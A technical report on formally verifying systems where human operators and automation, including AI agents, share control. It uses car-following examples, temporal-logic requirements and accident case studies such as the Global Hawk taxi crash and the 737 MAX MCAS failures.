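# Verifying systems in which humans and AI share control

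## What shared control is and what it means to verify a system

Shared control is any arrangement in which a person's decisions and a machine's decisions both affect the outcome of one task. A driver who has switched on adaptive cruise control shares control of the car's speed with it. An office worker shares control of a calendar with a language-model agent that can book meetings. The person is called the operator and the machine is called the automation. Whichever of them issues the command that takes effect at a given moment has authority at that moment. A system is mixed-initiative if either party may start, take over or change an action.

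Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, usually with software that searches for the proof. Chip designers do this routinely. When a person and a machine share control, the requirement concerns what they do together, so the proof needs a description of both.

Some engineers use "shared control" more narrowly. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) reserves the term for a person and a machine acting through one physical input, such as a steering wheel, and uses "cooperative control" for everything broader. This report uses the wide sense of "shared control" because the narrow one excludes cases such as an agent that drafts a payment and waits for a person to approve it with a click.

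### Where the terms come from

J. C. R. Licklider observed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that the human operator had supplied the initiative and the direction in earlier man-machine systems. He hoped for a much closer partnership. By 1970, researchers in computer-aided teaching were using the term "mixed-initiative dialogue" for one part of that partnership, an exchange in which the student could question the program as well as answer it.

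Control engineers came to shared control through remotely operated machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people direct underwater vehicles that do part of the work themselves, which engineers call supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as an arrangement in which the operator sets the initial conditions, watches, and occasionally makes adjustments, while a computer closes the control loop. This means the computer repeatedly reads the sensors and acts on the readings without a person in between.

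In the 1990s, interface designers argued over whether software should act for its users or give them better tools for acting themselves. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999) applied "mixed-initiative", an older term from teaching programs, to approaches between these two positions. In the same year, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a working example, a scheduling assistant called LookOut. Researchers on software agents meanwhile spoke of adjustable autonomy. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe use this term to mean that an agent varies its own autonomy, typically by transferring a decision to a human user in a key situation. They regard whether and when to transfer the decision as the field's basic research problem.

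An AI can take the initiative while the human keeps authority over it. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people worked on sliding-block puzzles with an AI helper. In one version, players pressed a button for help, and in the other, help came automatically after an idle time they had chosen beforehand. Players could stop the helper in both versions, so only who started the help changed. They solved the puzzles about equally well in both versions but thought better of the helper that started on its own.

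Researchers now use the same vocabulary for language-model agents. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a model and a person in a maze where either could reach the target, and had the model decide each turn who would move. The three models that could solve the maze alone gave the person roughly 80% of first moves when the person's route was shorter, and almost none otherwise. The human players were four of the paper's authors, so the results describe these models but provide little evidence about people in general.

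### Four ways to share one car

One example of shared control is a car following another in a single lane. The driver of the following car is the operator. The automation measures the gap to the lead car and can command the engine and the brakes. The example is convenient because the driver and the automation share control of a single quantity, the acceleration of the following car.

Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. The lead car holds its speed, and the following car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The driver has misjudged the situation and presses the accelerator, commanding an acceleration of +1 m/s², while the automation commands −5 m/s². To avoid a collision, the car must slow by at least 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s².

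Under switching, one party has all the authority. The car stops closing in after 10 metres if the automation has it, but the cars collide in under two seconds if the driver does. The outcome therefore depends largely on who can trigger the switch. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014), Li, Sadigh and colleagues let the driver take authority at any time with a button or a pedal, and the driver's output then overwrites the automation's. Pressing the pedal is both a takeover, which is a transfer of authority from the automation to the operator, and an override, which is a command that replaces the other party's without its consent. The automation can also override the driver, as when emergency braking ignores the accelerator.

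Blending combines both commands into one. With equal weights, the car gets (1 − 5)/2 = −2 m/s², which is less than the 2.5 m/s² of braking needed, so the cars collide, although the automation's command alone would have prevented the collision. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) warns that a blended action can be worse than one of the actions that went into it. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, add the two commands instead of averaging them, and the sum of −4 m/s² would stop the car in time. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, point out that switching is a special case of blending in which one side gets all the weight. For commands that cannot be averaged, such as "up" and "right", they blend the probabilities of choosing each.

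A safety filter passes the driver's command through unchanged as long as the car stays in a safe set, and otherwise changes it only as much as needed. Suppose the safe set contains every situation from which full braking still prevents a collision. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, full braking at 8 m/s² uses up 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres of the gap. The gap is 20 metres, so the filter lets the driver accelerate. A little over a second later, the gap is down to about 8 metres, full braking needs nearly all of it, and the filter brakes as hard as it can. *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016) describes a car of this type and supports the design with a proof. The driver may accelerate while a verified constraint holds, and the controller takes over when the constraint fails.

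Few drivers would like a filter that waits until the last possible moment to intervene. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) describes automation that reacts earlier and in stages. In its simulated car-following task, the automation accepts the driver's acceleration in normal conditions, issues a warning when risk rises, and forces braking when risk becomes critical. The paper's example limits are a headway (the gap divided by the following car's speed) of 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of 2 seconds. At 25 m/s our driver has a headway of 0.8 seconds, so this automation would already have reacted.

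The remaining way to share control is for the automation to propose a change and make it only if the operator approves. This would fail in the emergency, because if the driver needs a second and a half to respond, less than 4 metres of gap remain and the car would need more than twice the braking it has. Approval suits slower decisions, such as whether to speed up after the lead car turns off.

Horvitz worked out when a machine should act without asking. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, and give each of the four outcomes (acting or not, wanted or not) a value between 0 and 1. Acting is better than doing nothing when

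*p* · *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, unwanted) > *p* · *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(wait, unwanted).

If the right choice is worth 1 in either case, an unwanted action 0.2, and a missed opportunity 0.4, then acting is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 0.57. LookOut could also ask the user. Current assistants face the same choice with higher stakes. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that may move a routine appointment on its own but should not cancel an important meeting. The assistant becomes useless if it asks too often, but users stop trusting it if it doesn't ask often enough.

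### What goes into a proof and what comes out

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a process with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. The output is a yes or no answer to whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If the answer is yes, some tools also provide a proof. If it is no, there is normally a counterexample, which is a run in which the property fails.

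For the car, the system is the automation and the vehicle's physics, and the property is that the gap never reaches zero. A property stated this precisely is a specification. The lead car is part of the environment. The driver could be counted as part of either the system or the environment. Hajnorouzi and colleagues group the driver's actions with the environment's because the automation cannot choose them.

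The simplest models consist of states and transitions. A state is a snapshot of everything relevant, and a transition is a permitted step from one state to another. In a simplified version of the car example, the gap to the lead car is 3, 2, 1 or 0 units, and a gap of 0 is a crash. While the automation coasts, the lead car may slow down, which shrinks the gap by one unit per step, and the driver may accelerate, which shrinks it by another. While the automation brakes, it overrides the accelerator, and the gap stays the same or grows by one unit, up to 3.

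Model checking is an automatic search of every reachable state. Suppose the automation brakes only at gap 1 and the car starts at gap 3. The search finds that 3 can lead to 2, and that 2 can lead straight to 0, a crash, if the lead car slows just as the driver accelerates. The run 3, 2, 0 is a counterexample, and the repair is to brake at gap 2 as well. With the new rule, the search reaches only 3, 2 and 1, which proves that the car cannot crash in this model, however long the run.

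Real gaps are not whole numbers, and no search can list every real number. Theorem proving replaces the search with a logical argument, which software checks. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) writes the claim to be proved as

init → [M] guarantee,

which means that if the initial condition holds, every run of the program M leads only to states where the guarantee holds. The proof usually turns on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step can destroy. In the adaptive cruise control example of *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) the invariant is, in essence,

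*d* > 0 and 2*Bd* ≥ *v*²,

where *d* is the gap, *v* the closing speed and *B* the strongest braking. This is the safe set of the filter above: there is always room for an emergency stop. The automation decides afresh at least every *T* seconds, and it may choose an acceleration *a* only if the room will still be there at the next decision:

2*B*(*d* − *vT* − ½*aT*²) > (*v* + *aT*)².

A further condition covers cases where the gap reaches its minimum between two decisions. If no *a* meets the conditions, the automation brakes with full force. *T* limits only the time between decisions, so the proof holds however long the drive lasts.

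### Requirements in temporal logic

"The gap never reaches zero" is a statement about a whole run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four main operators for such statements, where *p* and *q* are facts that are true or false at each step:

- □*p* ("always"): *p* is true now and at every later step.
- ◇*p* ("eventually"): *p* is true now or at some later step.
- ○*p* ("next"): *p* is true at the next step.
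- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* becomes true at some point, and *p* is true at every step before that.

Many papers write G, F and X for the first three. The basic requirement on the car is □¬crash, where ¬ means "not". The formula □(warning → ◇braking) requires braking to eventually follow every warning. *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) uses two "next" operators in a row to set a deadline, so that whenever cruise control is in its gap-keeping mode, the car must have the desired headway two steps later. In the simulation, that headway was 2.4 ± 0.2 seconds.

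Specifications usually combine safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, with liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. Safety alone is not enough, because a parked car satisfies □¬crash (it never crashes) without getting anywhere. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car joining a busy motorway, where the safest course is to wait for an empty road that may never come.

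Almost no requirement holds in every conceivable situation, so most specifications have the form "assumptions imply guarantees". An example is "if the lead car never brakes harder than 8 m/s², then the gap never reaches zero". If the lead car does brake harder, the formula is true even if the cars collide, because an implication with a false premise is true. A proof of such a formula therefore establishes the guarantees only when the assumptions hold.

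### Games, synthesis and chance

Model checking verifies a finished controller, whereas reactive synthesis constructs one from the specification that is guaranteed to meet it under any permitted behavior of the environment. In the worst case, the time needed for synthesis from full LTL grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Li and colleagues therefore use a restricted class called GR(1), whose formulas have the form "assumptions imply guarantees" and for which a much faster algorithm exists. According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, synthesis also needs the coarsest models of any approach. Testing, by contrast, can handle the most realistic systems but provides no guarantees.

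The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the automation and everything the automation cannot control. In the simplified car example, it starts with every position that is not a crash. It then deletes any position from which the automation has no move guaranteed to lead to a remaining position, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the automation can brake, positions 3, 2 and 1 all remain, and the moves that keep the car within them form a winning strategy, which is to brake at 1 and 2. If the automation instead has only a warning light that the driver may ignore, positions 1 and 2 are deleted because the gap can fall to zero from either. Position 3 is deleted next because it can lead to them. No positions remain, so the specification is not realisable, meaning that no controller satisfies it against every permitted environment. Hajnorouzi and colleagues respond to such a result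 by refining their model of the driver or by giving the automation more actions.

A game accounts for the worst case but not for how likely it is. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds the likelihoods. It consists of states, actions and, for each action in each state, the probability of each possible next state. A strategy picks the action in each state, possibly at random. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance remains, so software can compute the probability that a run satisfies an LTL formula. In a small example from Cubuktepe and colleagues, two successive choices determine the probability of reaching an unwanted state. One strategy gives 0.36, a fair coin toss at each choice gives 0.25, and a third strategy gives 0.16. If the specification allows at most 0.21, only the third strategy meets it. For the car, the action "sound the warning" might lead to braking with probability 0.9 and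 to no reaction with probability 0.1. Those two probabilities are a human model, the mathematical description of the operator's behaviour on which the proof relies.

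## Why proofs get harder when a person shares control

An engineer can look up how hard a car brakes because the brakes were built to a specification. Drivers have no specification, so the probability that a driver brakes after a warning, say 0.9, has to come from watching drivers or from guesswork. If that estimate is wrong, the conclusion of a proof that uses it may be wrong too.

### What the operator adds to the problem

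One model can describe every robot of the same type, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people can't be modeled this way because there is no "typical" human. A proof of the form "assumptions imply guarantees" needs an assumption about the human driver, and nobody knows a useful one that holds for all drivers.

Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, needed a model of the operator to construct flight plans for a surveillance drone that a person partly controls. The models they found were too abstract, covered only tasks with two choices, or had the wrong mathematical form for synthesis. They therefore created a hypothetical operator based on broad trends in research on human performance, such as people making more errors under stress and fewer as they become proficient.

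The automation also can't detect much of what matters about an operator. Suppose again that a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The driver may be about to overtake, or may be reading a phone. The automation can wait about 1.4 seconds for the driver to steer. After that, braking would interrupt a late overtaking manoeuvre, but waiting longer would allow a collision if the driver doesn't steer. If the sensor readings are the same in both cases, the automation has to respond the same way. A specification that forbids both collisions and interrupting a deliberate manoeuvre may therefore be realisable only if the automation can detect the driver's intent.

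Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems that monitor attention by tracking the driver's eyes with a camera, and suggest a break if the driver stares. But attention also drifts during a task. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which people watched for infrequent signals. Participants' response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of the initial rate. If drivers' response rates fell in the same way, a response probability of 0.9 would drop to between 0.63 and 0.72.

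Operators also change their behavior as they get used to a machine. According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, people cut corners and leave less room around obstacles once a machine is familiar, and they may give it less input as they come to trust it. A model of the operator fitted to one automated system can therefore be wrong for the next. Suppose drivers respond to 90% of warnings, and engineers add automatic braking that catches 90% of the cases the drivers miss. From the old data, the engineers calculate that 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous situations will end in a crash. If drivers come to rely on the brakes and respond to only half the warnings, 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% will. That is still lower than the 10% without automatic braking, but five times what the engineers calculated.

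Takeovers take time, and the car keeps moving in the meantime. If the driver needs *τ* seconds to respond and then brakes fully, a car closing at speed *v* with maximum braking *B* needs a gap of at least

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*B*).

If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², a driver asked to take over 20 metres from a stationary obstacle has 1.375 seconds to start braking. A driver who needs 4 seconds must be asked more than 46 metres away, when nothing looks wrong yet. The automation therefore has to predict that far ahead that it will need help.

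The party taking over may also be wrong about the state of the machine. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes an accident in which a crew sent an engine-stop command to a US Army Shadow drone that had been damaged on landing. The drone's damaged antenna could not receive it, so the command stayed pending in the ground software. The same ground station then took control of a second Shadow, which received the engine-stop command and crashed. In most of the handover accidents Williams reviewed, the receiving side lacked awareness of system settings. Most of these accidents involved transfers between people or control stations, but a driver who takes over from an autopilot can make the same kind of mistake.

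Each of these features adds a variable to the model, which multiplies the number of states by the number of values that variable can take. The simplified car in the previous section had 4 states, one for each possible gap. With 5 automation modes, there are 20. The driver may believe the automation is in any of the 5 modes, which makes 100 states, including those where the belief is wrong and the driver has mode confusion. Adding 2 levels of attention, 4 possible intentions and 10 levels of trust brings the total to 8,000, and a 10-step takeover timer brings it to 80,000 for a road with only one other car.

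This growth is the state explosion problem. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes compact representations and abstractions that delay it, but reports that model checking was still limited in the size of system it could handle. Models that mix discrete and continuous quantities could have no more than about half a dozen continuous variables at the time. One of the review's examples is a medical syringe pump with 54 interface states. To check that a user could get from every state to every other, the analysts had to consider 54 × 53 = 2,862 ordered pairs, even without a model of the user.

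### Two safe commands and one collision

Verifying the automation alone and training the operator well does not prove that the pair is safe, because two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. For example, if an obstacle lies straight ahead, the operator might steer to pass 2 metres to its left while the automation steers to pass 2 metres to its right. A system that blends the two commands equally will drive straight into the obstacle.

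Other weights do little better. Count positions to the right as positive, and let *w* be the operator's share of the blend. The car then ends up at

−2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 − 4*w*

metres from the obstacle's centre line. If the car needs 1.5 metres of clearance, it hits the obstacle for every *w* between 0.125 and 0.875, which is three-quarters of the possible range.

The earlier braking example failed for a different reason. Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder was safe, but the driver's command fell short of that. If both commands had been safe, any average of them would have been safe too, because the average of two numbers in an interval lies in that interval. An obstacle splits the safe commands into two separate intervals, so the set of safe commands is not convex, and an average of two safe commands can fall in the gap between the intervals.

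A proof about the automation alone shows that the car misses the obstacle if the wheels follow the automation's command. Under blending, the wheels follow a mix of the automation's and the driver's commands, so the proof, though valid, no longer applies. Switching can also make it inapplicable. If control passes between the driver and the automation every tenth of a second, the car barely leaves its original line. Safety filters avoid this problem by checking the command that reaches the wheels.

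### The modelling dilemma

Any proof about a human and an AI sharing control needs an assumption about what the human might do. The most cautious assumption is that the human might do anything, but then usually no useful guarantee holds. For example, a driver who can always override the automation can steer into a wall. If the automation can override the driver instead, as when its brakes override the accelerator, a guarantee may hold for every possible driver, but the driver loses authority whenever the two disagree.

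Feng and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem with their drone. At certain checkpoints, the operator could choose the drone's next road. In the worst case, the operator sends it around the same loop forever, and it never visits the remaining places on its list. No real operator would do this, so they assumed that, with some fixed probability, the operator leaves the choice of road to the automation. This assumption made the worst case tolerable, but only for operators who delegate that often.

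Seshia and colleagues note that if the model permits far more behaviour than the real environment produces, the verifier reports so many false alarms that its output is useless. An engineer who has dismissed hundreds of counterexamples in which the driver does something absurd may well dismiss one that reveals a real fault.

A proof that assumes a typical operator may leave out the rare act that kills someone. Suppose engineers record 10,000 emergency stops and no driver presses the wrong pedal. A model that copies these frequencies gives the error a probability of zero, and a proof based on it doesn't cover any run in which the error occurs. But if the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a sample of this size would contain no errors about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a million emergency stops would include about 300 with the wrong pedal.

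More data narrows the uncertainty without removing it. Seshia and colleagues want a learned model to include its own uncertainty, so that the verifier works with a range, here from 0 to 0.0003, instead of a single number. The proof then covers the case where the driver presses the wrong pedal, which makes the guarantee weaker. This is probably the best way to handle errors that engineers have anticipated. But it doesn't cover acts missing from the model, and choosing a kind of human model largely means choosing which acts to leave out.

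### A drone on a taxiway

On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk, a large US Air Force surveillance drone, landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California and came to a stop. It then accelerated and left the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. Feng and colleagues write that the operator had commanded it to taxi at 6 knots (11 km/h), but it reached 155 knots (287 km/h).

Williams traces the higher number to the mission plan, which software had prepared as a list of waypoints. Whenever two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount, the software assumed a descent and set the speed between them to 155 knots. The developers had not expected two waypoints on the ground to differ that much, but two did. The crew did not know the plan contained this speed. Williams does not mention the 6-knot command. He says only that the drone went too fast to make a turn, so the programmed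 speed is better established than the speed the drone reached.

A Global Hawk pilot gives high-level commands and has no stick or throttle (Merlin 2013, *Crash Course*), so the crew had little chance to correct the error by hand. The accident board blamed a software glitch (Liang 2000, *Air Force*), whereas Williams writes that the software was "performing as designed". Both descriptions are fair. The rule was sensible for a descending aircraft, and the order to taxi was sensible too, but nobody had made sure that the two were safe together.

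Model checking could have found this error. The requirement "on the ground, the planned speed never exceeds the taxi limit" is short, and a search over possible waypoint altitudes would have produced the fatal pair as a counterexample. This doesn't require a theory of how the operator thinks, but someone has to write a requirement for the whole system that includes taxiing.

### An airliner that kept pushing its nose down

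The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case because its safety assessment depended on what pilots would do. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

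False sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the original safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement and counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised.

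Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser. On the real flights, the sensor fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. According to the NTSB, these alerts added to the crews' workload, and the pilots' responses on three flights did not match what Boeing had assumed. On Lion Air 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but the nose-down setting remained and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the power later came back on and MCAS then acted once more.

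On the third flight, a different crew flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed and landed safely. ThePrint reports that the assessment allowed pilots one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. This crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, 55 times those four seconds, to work out what was happening and stop MCAS.

Accounts conflict on how severe a failure Boeing considered. Indonesia's final report found that Boeing's engineers had considered only three seconds of MCAS movement and no repeated activations, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests had included the full movement MCAS could command. In both accounts, Boeing did not test repeated activations with the other alerts sounding.

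Boeing's assessment, though informal, resembled a formal proof in that its guarantee depended on an assumption. If pilots responded promptly, the failure would be manageable. That may well have been true, but it did not protect crews who responded differently.

### What AI-written proofs make cheaper

Bolton and colleagues named expert labour as a main limit on theorem proving. Highly trained people had to guide the software through each proof, and the more expressive the logic, the less of the work the software could do. This limit is now much weaker. As of late 2026, AI systems write machine-checked proofs of new research results in mathematics, and the cruise-control argument in the previous section is less demanding than these. Because separate software checks every step, engineers do not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

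When proofs take less work, state explosion is also less of a problem, because a proof by invariant does not list the states. Model checking was often the more attractive method because it ran without expert guidance, but that advantage shrinks as AI takes over guiding the proofs. Adaptation also becomes somewhat easier to handle. If drivers respond to half the warnings instead of 90%, engineers can change the number and redo the proof, or try to prove the same guarantee for many different drivers and see where it fails.

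The model of the human has to be validated separately from the proof. An AI system can prove the claim "if the driver brakes fully within 1.375 seconds, the cars do not collide", and a checker can confirm the proof, but someone still has to measure whether drivers brake that quickly. Bolton and colleagues note that every form of formal verification has this problem, because analysis of an invalid model may find faults that the real system does not have and miss faults that it does. A better prover also cannot reveal the driver's intent to the automation or make a takeover faster. If no controller can meet the specification, a better prover will only help engineers find that out sooner.

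Proofs that take little effort to produce can still rest on contradictory assumptions. Suppose a long operator model includes the assumption that the driver always responds within one second and, elsewhere, the assumption that the driver always takes at least two. Contradictory assumptions imply every guarantee, so a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the car never crashes, because each step is valid. Engineers can check for such contradictions automatically, for instance by searching for a single run that satisfies all the assumptions, but they cannot automatically check whether real drivers resemble the model.

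### Whether it helps to write the assumptions down

Kress-Gazit and colleagues accept that verifying a complete human-robot system is unrealistic, but they still defend formal models. Engineers have to state their assumptions about the person to build such a model. Stating them exposes the limits of the guarantee and helps engineers design a system that degrades gracefully when an assumption fails.

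The drone example supports this defence. Its developers relied on an assumption about ground waypoints that they had apparently never noticed. With a formal model, they would have had to state the assumption or deal with a counterexample.

The 737 MAX is a less favourable case for writing assumptions down. Boeing had stated its assumptions, and they agreed with the regulator's guidance. Indonesian investigators said these were consistent with industry guidelines but still "turned out to be incorrect", according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The written assumptions made it easier for investigators to see what had gone wrong, but by then two aircraft had crashed.

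A formal version would have required more precision. "The pilot will take immediate action" has no meaning in a timed model until someone replaces "immediate" with a number of seconds, which a simulator test can refute. The model would also have needed a rule for what MCAS does after the pilot responds. With the five-second rule included, a search would have reached the second, third and twentieth activations. But an engineer who left the alerts out of the simulator could just as easily have left them out of the model.

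Writing an assumption down helps mainly if somebody tests it, either before the system goes into service or while it is running. Seshia and colleagues propose choosing assumptions that the system can monitor in operation. Some facts about the operator are easy to monitor. For example, a car can time how long its driver takes to respond to warnings, and keep a longer gap if the driver takes more than 1.375 seconds. The driver's intention to overtake is much harder to monitor, because the car may detect it only when the driver turns the wheel.

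## Writing requirements for the operator and the automation together

When a driver and automation share control of a car, the requirements have to cover both what the driver commands and what the car does. Let *h* be the acceleration the driver commands, *u* the acceleration the car carries out, and *d* the gap to the car ahead. Under manual control, *u* = *h* at every moment. When the automation shares control, *u* and *h* can differ, and much of the work in writing requirements is deciding when to allow this.

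### Requirements on one car

The basic safety requirement is □(*d* > 0): the gap never reaches zero. It doesn't mention *h*, so a crash counts as a violation whoever caused it. Li and colleagues write a version for a road divided into numbered squares, where no two cars may occupy the same square. For their own car, A, this is a guarantee. For the other two cars, B and C, it is an assumption, so if B and C collide with each other, nothing is guaranteed any more. Car A must also follow B:

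□(A sees B → ○(A sees B)),

which means that if A can see B now, it can still see B at the next step.

A requirement with a deadline has to count steps. Let ◇≤2 *p* mean that *p* is true now or within the next two steps, and let a step last half a second. A driver who is 20 metres behind another car and closing at 10 m/s has 1.375 seconds to start full braking, so two steps are soon enough but three are too late. The formula □(warning → ◇≤2 driver brakes) belongs among the assumptions, because no controller can guarantee what the driver does. The formula □(warning → ◇≤2 car brakes) can be a guarantee, since the automation can brake if the driver does not.

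Minimal intervention limits how far the automation may interfere with the driver. The simplest version is

□(safe(*h*) → *u* = *h*),

where safe(*h*) means that the car could still avoid a collision after following the driver's command until the next decision. This rules out needless interventions but not excessive ones, as the automation may still brake at 8 m/s² when 3 would do. A stricter version requires *u* to be the safe command closest to *h*.

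Even then, "minimal" depends on the measure. Suppose the same driver holds the accelerator at +1 m/s². The automation can brake at 2.5 m/s² immediately, which changes the driver's command by 3.5 m/s² for 4 seconds. Or it can wait until only full braking is enough, and then change the command by 9 m/s² for about 1.4 seconds. The early intervention makes a smaller change, but the late one is shorter and scores lower when size is multiplied by duration (about 12.5, compared with 14). The closest-safe-command formula leads to the late intervention, as does the safety filter described earlier.

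In some systems, too much help is a failure. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a rehabilitation robot that must keep a patient upright but otherwise stay out of the way, so that the patient benefits from the exercise. They point out that the physical state of the robot and patient does not show whether the robot is helping too much. The model probably needs another variable for what the patient could have done alone, which is hard to measure while the robot is helping.

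A probability limit can apply to a whole trip or to each step separately, and the two are easy to confuse. The formula P≥0.999(□(*d* > 0)) requires the whole trip to be free of crashes with probability at least 0.999. The formula □(P(*d* > 0) ≥ 0.999) applies the same limit to each step, which is far weaker. If the risks at different steps are independent, a trip of 1,000 steps, a little over eight minutes, could meet this limit and still have only a 0.999^1000, or about 37%, chance of being free of crashes. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) introduces a logic that places probabilities inside the formula's basic statements, which suits facts the automation is unsure of, such as where another car is.

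A requirement can also limit an expected value, for example to at most two interventions per hour on average. A system can meet this requirement even if some drivers have far more than two. If 99 drivers have no interventions in an hour and one driver has 200, the average is two.

An objective can also combine the probability of completing a task with a penalty for departing from what the user intends. In *Provably Correct Shared Control for Human-Embedded Autonomous Systems*, Topcu applies this to a wheelchair that a person steers through brain signals, and adds a safety constraint. The controller infers the user's intention with a classifier, so how well it can respect that intention depends on the classifier's accuracy. With the least classifier noise, 90% of tasks succeeded and took about 28 seconds, whereas with the most noise 57% succeeded and took 78 seconds.

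### Why "can always regain control" is not an LTL formula

If "driver" means that the driver has authority, the LTL formula □◇driver means that whenever the driver lacks control, they eventually regain it. This is the obvious way to write "the driver can always regain control", but it doesn't express that requirement. The formula is false if the driver leaves the automation on forever, even if nothing prevents a takeover.

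No LTL formula can express "the driver can always regain control". An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs do. Suppose one car has a button that gives the driver control, and another has no button, so the automation drives forever. If a formula did express the requirement, the car with the button would satisfy it, so the formula would be true of every run of that car, including the one in which the driver never presses the button. That is the only run of the car without a button, so that car would satisfy the formula too, even though its driver can never regain control.

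Branching-time logic avoids this by describing the tree of possible futures instead of one run. Computation tree logic (CTL), the best-known example, puts A ("on every run from here") or E ("on at least one run from here") in front of each temporal operator. The requirement becomes

A□ E◇ driver,

meaning that from every reachable state, at least one possible future gives the driver control. The car with the button satisfies this and the other car does not.

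The formula is still weaker than most drivers would want. It holds even if the automation might hand over only in an hour's time, whether or not the driver asks. A more useful requirement is that the driver can press the button in every state, A□ E○ button, and that pressing it always gives the driver control at the next step, □(button → ○driver). The second part is ordinary LTL, but it is not enough on its own. The car without a button satisfies it because no button press ever occurs.

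Li and colleagues can use LTL because they build the driver's ability to take over into the model. Their driver may become active at any step, for instance by pressing a pedal, so the possible runs include a takeover at every moment. This works as long as the real car has the controls that the model assumes.

### Four criteria for calling the driver

In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described five levels of driving automation. At level 0 the driver does everything. Level 1 automates single functions, and level 2 automates at least two together, such as steering and speed, while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the driver may hand over all safety-critical functions in certain conditions, but must be available to take control occasionally, with a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". At level 4 the car does everything. Most engineers now use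 a six-level scale from the standards body SAE International, in which level 3 means much the same.

UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance requires drivers using level 2 systems to monitor the road and the system permanently. A level 3 driver does not have to, so the car must detect when the driver needs to take over and alert them.

Li and colleagues turned the level 3 description into four criteria. In their design, a signal called auto is true while the automation may drive and false when the driver should take over. *F*(*q*) is true if the state *q* is failure-prone, meaning that a violation is imminent or the surroundings can force one. *T* is the driver's response time in steps.

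- *Monitoring.* The value of auto depends only on what has happened up to the current input from the environment, and never on a prediction.
- *Minimally intervening.* The controller minimises a cost with two parts: the probability that the environment goes on to force a failure after the call, and the cost of having the driver in control.
- *Prescient.* The signal becomes false at least *T* transitions before any unsafe state.
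- *Conditionally correct.* If auto is true in state *q*, then *F*(*q*) is false. If auto changes to false in *q*, then *F*(*q*′) is false for every state *q*′ reachable from *q* within *T* − 1 transitions.

With *T* = 3, for example, the automation must keep the car out of failure-prone states at the call and for the next two steps. The third step after the call may be unsafe, because the driver should be in control by then.

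The controller must warn the driver *T* steps ahead without making predictions. An algorithm, explained in a later section, works out before the drive which situations could lead to failure, so that on the road the controller only has to recognise them. "Minimally intervening" here means demanding as little of the driver's attention as possible, whereas for a safety filter it means changing the driver's commands as little as possible. A system that does well by one of these measures can still do badly by the other.

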